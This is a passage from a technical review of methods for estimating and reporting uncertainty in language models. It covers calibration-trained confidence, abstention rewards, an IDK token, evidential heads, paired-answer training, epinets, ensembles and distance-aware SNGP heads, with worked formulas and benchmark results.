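The choice of training questions also matters. When Li and colleagues trained on grade-school math instead of HotpotQA, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23 instead of 0.04, and the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.60 instead of 0.68. RLCR models trained on math had an average AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects. A version that first imitated 500 written analyses was better calibrated on those subjects but less accurate, at 44% compared with 51% without this step. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer slot. A short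 warning in the prompt raised its accuracy to 50%.

Part of what these models learn may be which questions are hard for language models in general. ConfTuner's average AUROC was still 0.64 when the model stated its confidence before answering, compared with 0.67 when it did so afterwards. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model whose hidden states Llama could not read. Llama's ratings had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Confidence based on general signs of difficulty is useful, but it can fail on subjects where those signs are different.

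The experiments on all three methods used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models may have a better internal signal to report, but these results can't show whether they do.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A reward can also encourage honesty without asking for a number. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected reward for answering is

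$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering therefore pays only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points. (The paper that proposed this rule for language-model tests, by Kalai and colleagues, lists the penalty for 75% as 2, which would actually set the threshold at 67%.)

Ordinary grading sets $t$ to zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that hallucinations survive post-training because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Their argument shows that this incentive exists, but not how many hallucinations it causes.

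They propose stating the threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks. Answering exactly when $p$ exceeds the stated threshold $t$ is then the best policy for every $t$. If the penalty is hidden, the best level of caution differs from test to test, so no model can be best on all of them.

The Brier penalty is closely related to this rule. Multiply all the rewards by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. Now let a model with confidence $q$ answer whenever $q$ exceeds $t$, and average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If its answer is wrong, the average cost of giving it is

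$$\int_0^q t\,dt = \frac{q^2}{2}$$

and if its answer is right, the average reward it misses by abstaining is

$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2}$$

Each is half the Brier penalty. The Brier penalty thus tests the model at every threshold at once, while a fixed threshold teaches it only whether $p$ is above or below one value. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 50%. When they later asked it to give its confidence as a number, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this model had never been trained to state numerical confidences.

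A rule with the right optimum can still be hard to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats answering as an action that the model takes with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v$ a learned score. If answering has an expected reward of $r$, the gradient with respect to $v$ is

$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,r$$

Suppose the threshold is 75%, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Answering scores an average of 0.6 on the first half and −2.6 on the second, or −1 overall. A model that starts out answering everything therefore first learns to answer less often on both halves. By the time it answers 1% of questions, the factor in front of $r$ has fallen from a maximum of 0.25 to about 0.01, so it learns very slowly that the first half was worth answering.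 The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, weakens in the same way. The paper concludes that such a model moves toward answering nothing and recovers extremely late, if at all.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in the larger of the models it tested.

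### A token for not knowing

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, build abstention into next-token prediction. They add one token, IDK, to the vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text with a modified target. Let $g$ be the probability that the model gives to the actual next token and $m$ the highest probability that it gives to any token. The target puts a share $\lambda$ on IDK and the rest on the actual token, where

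$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{g}{m}\right)$$

For example, if the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 15% for the last word, then $\lambda$ is 0.375 and the target is 62.5% "France" and 37.5% IDK. The factor of one half keeps IDK's target probability from exceeding the actual token's. When the actual token is already the model's top choice, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra term in the loss penalizes any probability on IDK.

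This method needs no questions with known answers, but its target is not a proper score for the chance of being right. The share $\lambda$ measures how far the actual token's probability falls below that of the most likely token, which is different from ignorance. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. $\lambda$ would then be zero, and training would not push the model toward IDK. In the milk example, "cup" had 67% and "glass" 24%. If the text continued with "glass", the target would put 32% on IDK, even though the model isn't missing any fact. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting the loss to tokens such as names, which should remove many cases like the milk example.

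In practice, the token worked better than these examples suggest. After training on a billion tokens of text, Mistral 7B still got 52% of TriviaQA right, while its wrong answers fell from 48% of all questions to about 20%. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, wrong answers fell from about 65% to 6%, but right answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%. The model thus withheld about 40% of the PopQA answers it used to get right, although the paper's abstract calls the loss of knowledge small. Across a group of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, right answers fell from 28% to 21%.

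Much of this trade-off was possible without the extra training. When the untrained model abstained if the probability of its first token fell below a cutoff, it also got about 21% of PopQA right, but it got 11% wrong, compared with the trained model's 6%. Sampling several answers and abstaining unless most of them agreed gave 52.5% right and 24% wrong on TriviaQA, close to the trained model's result. The new token's main advantage over repeated sampling is that it needs only one answer per question.

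The method failed in the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters. They initially gave IDK a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous and damaged their ability to predict text.

### One number for different kinds of doubt

Rewards based on correctness teach a model to predict whether a grader will accept its answer. A 50% chance of rejection can come from a missing fact, as with the village churches, or from an ambiguous question such as "When does the museum open?" The best report is 50% in both cases, so an abstention threshold treats them alike. An RLCR model may mention an ambiguity in its written analysis, but the reward depends only on the answer and the reported probability, so training doesn't check whether the stated reason is the real one.

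The grader's rules are a third source of doubt. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" at 40% confidence. Exact matching counts that as wrong, so training would push the model toward lower confidence in an answer many readers would accept.

Other graders have different weaknesses. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted TriviaQA answers that shared enough words with the reference, and Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge some answers. For math, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because grading errors could make training unstable. A proper scoring rule can't correct a biased grader, because the model scores best by reporting the true chance that the grader will mark its answer correct.

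Long answers are even harder to grade, because one response may contain dozens of claims with different chances of being true. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a long text as calibrated if it enables its readers to make calibrated predictions. Under this definition, graders don't have to label the whole text right or wrong, but they still need questions with known answers to check the readers' predictions.

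## Heads that output a spread of possible predictions

A model that reports its chance of being right gives 50% for both a fair coin and the two village churches. To tell these cases apart, a head has to output more than one probability. It can output a second-order distribution, which assigns weight to candidate distributions for the answer. For the coin, all the weight belongs on "heads 50%, tails 50%", while for the churches it should be split equally between "certainly the first village" and "certainly the second". The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, but the spread differs.

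A head that outputs a spread of predictions is easy to build but hard to train. The training data contain single answers rather than distributions, and the obvious ways of scoring a spread against a single answer do not reward accurate spreads.

### Splitting the entropy

Let $Q$ be the second-order distribution, $\theta$ a candidate distribution drawn from it, and $\bar\theta$ the average of the candidates. Then

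$$H(\bar\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[H(\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\mathrm{KL}(\theta \,\|\, \bar\theta)]$$

The entropy splits as before, with the choice of candidate prediction in place of the missing facts. The aleatoric part is now the average entropy of the candidates, and the epistemic part is how much they disagree.

The formula splits whatever $Q$ the head outputs, and the result doesn't show whether $Q$ is right. If a head mistakenly puts all its weight on 50/50 for the churches, the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric.

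### Evidential heads

An evidential head outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $\alpha_k$ for each option. These numbers behave like counts of past observations. The average probability of option $k$ is its share of the total count, and the distribution narrows as the total grows. For a coin, counts of (1, 1) make every chance of heads from 0% to 100% equally likely. Counts of (100, 100) give the same average but put most of the probability near 50%.

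| $Q$ for a two-way question | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Expected entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts (100, 100) | 50% | 3.5 points | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Counts (1, 1) | 50% | 29 points | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half on 0%, half on 100% | 50% | 50 points | 0 | 1 |

A simple way to get counts from logits is to set $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, which makes the average prediction exactly the softmax probability. With two possible tokens, adding 4.6 to both logits raises the counts from (1, 1) to about (100, 100) without changing the softmax output. Ordinary next-token training depends only on that output, so it doesn't control the total count. The total therefore has no clear meaning when an existing model's logits are read as counts, and making it meaningful requires a separate loss term.

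### Why single answers cannot teach the spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual losses can't do this job. One common loss scores every candidate in $Q$ against the actual answer and averages the results. Let $\theta$ now be the probability of heads, and let $c$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With the Brier penalty, the average is

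$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(\theta - c)^2\big] = (\bar\theta - c)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

The variance only adds to the loss. On a fair coin, the loss is 0.333 for counts of (1, 1), 0.251 for counts of (100, 100), and 0.250 for a head with all its weight on 50%.

An output head minimizes any loss averaged over candidate predictions by putting all its weight on the single best candidate, however little data there is. ConfTuner's average penalty favors a single confidence number in the same way. For example, after one coin toss that lands heads, the loss is lowest for an output head that is certain the coin always lands heads.

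The other obvious choice is to score only the average prediction. With the log loss, counts of (1, 1) and (100, 100) then both have a loss of exactly 1 bit on every toss. The gradient doesn't push the total count up or down, so the spread depends on the starting weights and any other terms in the loss.

Developers of evidential heads usually add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving $Q$ away from a uniform distribution. This prevents the collapse, but $\lambda$ then sets the spread. A general solution that Bengs and colleagues quote gives the best counts for the averaged log loss (in natural logarithms):

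$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p_k}{\lambda}$$

Here $p_k$ is how often option $k$ is right among the examples that the model can't tell apart. For a fair coin, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives counts of (6, 6) and a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives (51, 51), and a million more tosses wouldn't change them. The church questions get the same counts if the model can't tell them apart and the first village is right half the time, because $p_k$ is again 50%.

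In Bengs and colleagues' simulations, the penalty appears to be applied once to the whole dataset instead of once per example. $Q$ then did narrow with more coin tosses, much as a Bayesian's beliefs would, but its width still depended on $\lambda$. After ten tosses of a fair coin, $Q$ was a single point when $\lambda$ was 0.00001 and almost uniform when $\lambda$ was 10.

### Can evidential heads still be useful?

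Later work has criticized evidential heads. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) cites four papers for the judgment that they are unreliable, both for estimating uncertainty and for separating its two kinds.

A spread on an arbitrary scale can still flag errors, because the score only has to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The penalty lowers counts everywhere and training examples raise them, so an input unlike anything in training may end up with a low count. The loss doesn't guarantee this, though, because it is computed only on training inputs. Whether the head helps therefore has to be tested for each model against plain entropy, which requires nothing extra.

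A head can also output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each logit. This is awkward for language models, because the average of softmax over such a spread has no exact formula, and the cost of estimating it by sampling grows with the number of options. Mucsányi and colleagues avoid sampling by replacing the exponential in softmax with the logistic function. Each option's score is then approximately

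$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma^2/8}}$$

and dividing by the sum of the scores gives the probabilities. They tested this on images. The formula makes the spread cheap to use but doesn't make it honest. In a two-way choice where both logits have the same mean and variance, the average prediction is 50% for every value of $\sigma$, so a loss that scores only the average can't teach the head which value to report. Some of the methods they cover derive the variance from how closely the training data pin down the last layer, which comes nearer to measuring distance from learned examples.

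### Predicting two answers at once

All these losses use only one answer per question, which carries too little information. A coin that lands heads half the time and a set of church questions where the first village is right half the time produce the same stream of single answers. Pairs of answers to the same question differ between the two cases, because two coin flips can disagree while the correct answer to a church question stays the same. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question.

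| Pair of answers | Coin known to be fair | Fixed answer the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0.25 | 0 |
| B, then B | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Two tosses of a fair coin both land heads a quarter of the time. Two people who know the churches always give the same answer to the question, so a model that can't tell which village is right should give "first village" twice a probability of 0.5. The ordinary log loss on pairs of answers is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards the model for getting these probabilities right.

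Let $\theta_y$ be the true probability of answer $y$, which varies across the questions that the model treats alike. Then

$$P(y, y) - P(y)^2 = \mathbb{E}[\theta_y^2] - \mathbb{E}[\theta_y]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_y)$$

This variance is 0 for the coin and 0.25 for the churches. Bengs and colleagues point out that each question has only one true distribution, so there is no true $Q$ for a head to learn. Johnson and colleagues instead define a target over groups of questions. They call a model second-order calibrated if its reported variance matches how much the true probabilities vary among questions it can't tell apart, and they prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs.

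The method suits language models because it needs no new head. The training text contains the question, one answer and then another, and the model predicts them in order. When it predicts the second answer it can see the first, which Johnson and colleagues compare to a student who peeks at a neighbor's paper. An expert gains nothing by peeking. To test an answer $y$, they score it twice, once on its own and once after showing the model $y$ as if an expert had written it:

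$$C(y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid y)}$$

For a stranger's birthday, $P(y)$ is 1/365, but the probability should rise to about 1 once the model has been shown an expert's answer giving that date, so $C$ is about 0.3%. For the capital of France, suppose a quarter of experts write "It's Paris" and the model gives that answer a probability of 1/4. Showing the model one expert's "It's Paris" doesn't change the probability that the next expert will write the same, so $C$ is 1. Variety in wording therefore doesn't affect the measure, and answers don't have to be clustered by meaning.

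$C$ also limits how often the model makes things up. It equals $\mathbb{E}[\theta_y]^2 / \mathbb{E}[\theta_y^2]$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can't exceed the share of the group's questions for which $\theta_y$ is above zero. If the model answers only when $C$ is at least 95%, at most 5% of its answers will be ones that no expert would give. This guarantee requires good calibration on pairs, and it doesn't rule out misconceptions that some experts share.

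#### How well it works

Checking a reported variance requires knowing the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, and treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. They trained their method on two random labels per image and gave the competing methods the same two labels as separate examples. The table compares the squared error that each method predicted for its own probabilities with its actual squared error, summed over the labels. For the harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each image.

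| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential head | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet (explained below) | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The ensemble's result is the most worrying, because its errors nearly tripled on the harder version while its predicted error didn't change. Pair prediction's predicted error was the closest to its actual error on both versions, and closer still with a different backbone (0.054 predicted, 0.052 actual). The evidential head's accuracy was only 88.5% here, while the others reached 93% or more, so bad tuning may explain part of its result.

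The language test was small and artificial. A transformer with 19 million parameters learned to respond to requests like "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, such as its spelling or the fact that it is even. Early digits came up more often than late ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. The rate of false statements was usually at or below $1 - C$, as the theory requires. Filtering by $C$ let through more answers at a lower error rate than filtering by probability, by length-corrected probability or by clustering repeated samples. Calibration over whole sentences was imperfect. $C$ should never exceed 1, but it was 10,000 or more for some malformed answers, so the team filtered by how far $C$ was from 1 in either direction.

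The main obstacle is that few questions in pretraining text come with two answers from independent sources, and the method fails when the sources aren't independent. Two newspaper reports of the same coin toss always agree, so a model trained on such reports would treat the coin like the churches. Asking two people to answer each question is feasible for a fine-tuning set but not for trillions of tokens of web text.

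If every question is known to have exactly one right answer, pairs add no information, because the second answer would repeat the first. The variance is then $p(1-p)$, which a calibrated model's ordinary output already determines. Pairs become necessary when some questions have one answer, others have many, and the model can't reliably tell which is which.

### Epinets

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, also think in terms of joint predictions. Their example is a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. A classifier's 50/50 could mean that people disagree about the drawing or that the classifier hasn't learned what it shows, and only a prediction about two labels at once distinguishes these. Their method doesn't need two labels in training, however. It adds a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one:

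$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)],\, z\big)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the base network's logits, $\phi(x)$ its internal features (typically the last hidden layer), and $z$ a random vector, the epistemic index. Each draw of $z$ gives a different set of logits. If the prediction hardly changes with $z$, the uncertainty that remains counts as aleatoric. For the churches, an ideal epinet would favor one village for half the values of $z$ and the other village for the rest. To predict several answers jointly, one multiplies their probabilities for a fixed $z$ and then averages over draws:

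$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_{t} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_t, z)\big)_{y_t}\Big]$$

The symbol sg denotes a stop-gradient, so the epinet takes the features as input but its training signal can't change them through that route. Osband and colleagues found that this made training more reliable on new data. Sampling also takes little compute, because the large network runs once per input and only the epinet runs again for each $z$.

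The training loss is the ordinary log loss averaged over draws of $z$. This loss penalizes spread, so the spread has to come from somewhere else. The epinet is the sum of a trainable network and a "prior network" with random weights that never change. The prior network makes the logits vary with $z$ from the start. The trainable network learns to cancel this variation where there are training examples, but much of it remains where there are none. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, the team proved that a version of this procedure, which also adds noise to the training targets, approaches the exact Bayesian answer as $z$ gets longer. Large networks have no such guarantee, and the designer's choice of prior network sets the scale of the spread, much as $\lambda$ does for an evidential head.

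On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an epinet on a frozen image classifier made better joint predictions of labels than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, despite having fewer parameters in total than two of those classifiers. Its single-label predictions barely changed. Johnson and colleagues got a less favourable result in the comparison above, where the epinet's estimate of its error on the easier images was about a fifth of the actual error. The two findings are compatible, since an epinet can greatly improve joint predictions and still underestimate its error.

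#### Epinets on language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) attached an epinet to BERT, a text model with about 100 million parameters, and used it to choose which examples to label. At each step, the program was given 40 unlabelled examples and trained on the four whose predictions varied most with $z$. Across the classification tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, this method needed only about half the labels to match ordinary fine-tuning on the full data.

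Together with the control experiments, this is good evidence that the spread measured something beyond output confidence. Choosing the examples with the highest entropy worked worse, and on one large task it never reached the ordinary result. The team thinks this is because high-entropy examples include noisy or ambiguous ones, from which there is little to learn. An epinet with randomly chosen examples gave no such benefit, so the gain didn't come from the extra parameters. Ensembles of heads and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) also reduced the number of labels needed, but they required more computation. However, choosing useful training examples is a different task from catching wrong answers, and BERT picks from a few categories instead of writing text.

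In *Reducing LLM Hallucinations Using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023) tried using an epinet for next-token prediction, without success. They added it to a frozen Llama 2 7B whose logits they had already adjusted by contrasting late layers with early ones. On TruthfulQA, with a single best answer to choose, the adjusted model scored 31.2% without the epinet, 31.3% after one pass of epinet training, 25.1% after 50 passes and 27.3% after 100.

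They blame overfitting, and the training details support this. Because of memory limits, they trained an epinet with about 22 million parameters on only about 67,000 tokens from 600 web passages. They also considered training finished once the loss settled below 0.1. In natural logarithms that is a perplexity of about 1.1, compared with 18 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text, so the epinet had more or less memorized the passages. They also measured only whether the averaged prediction was more accurate, and didn't check whether predictions varied more with $z$ when the model was wrong, which is what an epinet is for. The idea remains almost untested on models that write text.

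### Ensembles of heads and adapters

The oldest way to get a spread is to train several models with different random starting weights or data orders and see where their predictions differ. Training several large language models just for this is rarely affordable. A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to train several small heads, or several sets of LoRA adapters, on one shared pretrained backbone.

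*RewardUQ* (2026) compares such shortcuts on reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them. It covers four designs:

- several small heads on a frozen backbone
- several LoRA adapters, each with its own head
- one model with dropout left on, run repeatedly
- one linear head with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Frozen features can only support a good uncertainty estimate if they already contain the information the task needs, so designs that freeze the backbone did well when it had already been trained as a reward model, but did worse than adapters and dropout when it was a general-purpose model.

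The spread is fragile, so the training loss includes two penalties to protect it. Heads that read the same features tend to converge, so the first penalty keeps each head near its own random starting weights. Reward models learn only from differences between scores, so each head could also drift up or down by its own constant, which would look like disagreement but carry no information. The second penalty prevents this by keeping the scores centered on zero.

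The designs differ a lot in how much computing they need. The experiments used backbones of up to 32 billion parameters with frozen features, but only up to 4 billion with adapters and dropout, which took too much computing at larger sizes. The study didn't test whether any of these uncertainty estimates improve a chatbot trained with the reward model.

### Distilling an ensemble

Distillation trains a small or single model to imitate one that takes more compute to run. Naively distilling an ensemble discards the disagreement between its members, which is what the ensemble was meant to capture. A student trained to match the members' average prediction gives 50/50 for the churches even if half the members put nearly all their probability on one village and half on the other.

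Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, keep the disagreement by training several small students, each on a different part of the data. Some systems already run small "draft" models that propose tokens for a large model to check, and the team uses models of this kind. If $q_k$ is the prediction of draft $k$, $q_{\text{mix}}$ the drafts' average and $p_T$ the average prediction of the large model's ensemble, their estimate is

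$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, p_T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, q_{\text{mix}}) + \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, p_T)$$

The first term on the right is disagreement among the drafts, and the second is their shared distance from the large model. The second term uses another student in place of $p_T$ to avoid running the ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter drafts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method cut the error in estimating the ensemble's uncertainty on grade-school math by up to 37% compared with other ways of training the drafts. The method detected hallucinations about as well as one that runs the large model many times with altered weights.

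The uncertainty estimate may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the drafts reproduce the uncertainty of an "ensemble" that consisted of three copies of one model with random noise added to the weights. The copies' disagreement depends on how much noise the team added, and it may have little to do with what the model failed to learn. Second, the second term also grows when the large model has learned something that the small ones haven't, so the estimate can be high where the large model is reliable. The method also adds little computation only if the drafts are already running, and a system that speeds up generation normally needs only one draft.

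### How much an ensemble can reveal

Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal a gap in their knowledge only if they fill it differently. If no training text mentions the parish, five separately trained models may all give each village 50%. Their disagreement is then zero, as it would be for a fair coin toss, so it doesn't show that the models lack information about the churches.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how large this blind spot is. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their pooled prediction, and $E$ the loss of a perfect predictor. Then

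$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}) + (L_{\text{ens}} - E)$$

For calibrated models, the left side is the total epistemic uncertainty. The first term on the right is the part that pooling removes, which they call visible. If pooling averages log probabilities, this term equals the average divergence between the pool and its members, so one can compute it without knowing the actual next token. The second term is the error the members share, which comparing them cannot reveal.

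Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. Across several families of public models and a set of small character-level ones, the visible part fell roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ lies between about 0.08 and 0.20. For the invisible part, $\gamma$ was between 0.17 and 0.33. In one family the exponents were 0.162 and 0.240, so a model ten times as large would have 31% less visible uncertainty and 42% less invisible uncertainty. If an ensemble in that family revealed 20% of the total uncertainty, one with members ten times as large would reveal about 23%.

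So the visible share grows slowly with size, but its level is hard to estimate because nobody knows $E$, the loss of a perfect predictor of web text. The team tried a range of plausible values for $E$, and for some of them the growth was small. Once training data and context length were past a moderate amount, increasing them further changed the spread little.

Even a partial view of uncertainty can be useful for ranking. The team used the divergence between a much larger model's prediction and a smaller model's as a proxy for the smaller model's true epistemic uncertainty on each token. In the larger public models, ensemble spread tracked this proxy better than a single model's entropy or a linear probe on the hidden states. This is one of the few direct comparisons between an ensemble and a probe, and the ensemble required several times as much compute.

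Cheap ensembles see much less. When members shared the first part of their training and then separated, the fraction of the spread they lost was approximately

$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where $b/T$ is the shared fraction. Separating halfway through loses 63% of the spread that independent models would have, and separating for only the last tenth loses about 82%. LoRA adapters did worse. Pairs of adapters trained from a checkpoint five-eighths of the way through had only a half to a quarter of the spread of fully trained branches from the same point. Combined with the formula, this leaves roughly 8 to 15% of the spread of independent models. Small heads on a finished backbone share even more, so they probably reveal less still, although the study didn't test them. These figures come from small character-level models and may not carry over exactly to large ones.

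Adding a loss term that rewards disagreement doesn't avoid this problem. It increased the spread at every model size, but mostly by making the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of pooling them. Independent training remains the best source of useful disagreement. But most of the ensembles still predicted text less well than one larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

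## Heads that measure distance from what was learned

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) measures how far an input's hidden state lies from those of the training examples. A distant state should get high uncertainty even if the logits strongly favor one answer. The method uses a single model, partly because ensembles miss the gaps that all their members share.

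An ordinary output head gives a token a high logit when the hidden state points strongly in the direction that favors that token, however far the state is from any training example.

Liu and colleagues justify the idea with a worst-case argument. Let $r$ be the probability that an input $x$ is of a kind covered by the training data, and let $K$ be the number of possible answers. On unfamiliar inputs the truth could be anything, and an even guess has the smallest worst-case loss under the Brier score or the log loss. The safest prediction is therefore

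$$p(y \mid x) = r\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + (1-r)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

If a model assigns 99% to one of two answers, but there is only a 30% chance that the question is of a familiar kind, the formula lowers the 99% to 65% by giving the other 70% of the weight to an even split between the answers. This works for a classifier with a few options. In a language model, spreading probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would produce gibberish, so it is more useful to report the distance score alongside the next-token distribution than to mix it in.

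### A Gaussian-process output head

The method, called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), changes both the output head and the backbone. The new head approximates a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs get similar outputs. It first turns the hidden state $h$ into $D$ features using a fixed random matrix $R$ and a fixed random offset $b$:

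$$\phi = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Rh + b)$$

The dot product of two such feature vectors is close to 1 when their hidden states are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. The head learns one weight per feature for each class, which gives the logits. It also computes a variance, which Mucsányi and colleagues write in its simplest form:

$$v(\phi) = \phi^\top \Big(I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \phi$$

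The sum runs over the training examples. Suppose there are two features and 99 training examples, all at (1, 0). The matrix in brackets is then diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so its inverse is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. The variance is 0.01 at (1, 0), where the examples are, and 1 at (0, 1), where there are none. At (0.6, 0.8), which lies partly in the direction of the examples, it is about 0.64.

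The variance formula doesn't use the labels, so if the 99 examples are tosses of a fair coin, the variance at (1, 0) is still 0.01, while the predicted probability of heads stays near 50%. The head can therefore represent low uncertainty about the probability of heads even though each toss is unpredictable.

The designer still sets the scale of the variance, as with evidential heads and epinets. The 1 in the example is the prior variance, the head's variance before it is fitted to any data. With a prior variance of 100, the variance would be 100 at (0, 1) but still about 0.01 at (1, 0).

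For classification, Liu and colleagues weight each training example by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model predicts for it. An example predicted at 99% gets a weight of only about 0.01, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there and a confident example provides little information about the exact logit. 99 such examples would lower the variance only from 1 to 0.51, while 99 examples predicted at 50% would lower it to 0.04.

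The head adds little computation. According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, each training step updates the weights, constrains the backbone as described below, and adds the new examples to the matrix. *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, uses 1,024 features, so one matrix has about a million entries. Separate matrices for 50,257 tokens would have about 53 billion entries in total, but the version Mucsányi and colleagues describe uses one variance for all classes.

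### Feature collapse

The variance can be high for an unfamiliar input only if the backbone maps that input to an unfamiliar state. If the backbone maps a new input to (1, 0) in the example, the variance is 0.01, and the head cannot detect that the input was new. This failure is called feature collapse.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) compares two networks with Gaussian-process heads on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. The ordinary fully connected network's predictions were certain even far from both groups. The other was a residual network whose layers were limited in how much they could stretch distances, and its predictions were certain near the training points and uncertain elsewhere.

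Training a classifier naturally leads to collapse, because the training doesn't reward preserving differences that don't affect the label. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested CenterLoss, a common training penalty that pulls the features of each class toward a shared center. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty improved accuracy but slightly lowered the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray also reports an AUROC of 0.883 for an ensemble, but comparing it with Ray's detector is unfair because the detector had trained on 5,000 pictures of house numbers from the same collection as one of the three test sets.

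Collapse only requires the final states of different prompts to be close compared with the distances the head treats as large. They don't have to be identical, and in language models they almost never are. The question about the two village churches probably has a final state close to those of many other questions about villages and churches, some of which the model can answer. A distance score would then mark it as familiar.

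### Limiting how much each layer can distort distances

SNGP's second change is meant to prevent collapse. Liu and colleagues want the backbone to satisfy

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, where $d$ is a meaningful distance between inputs. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The upper bound stops trivial changes from moving the state a long way.

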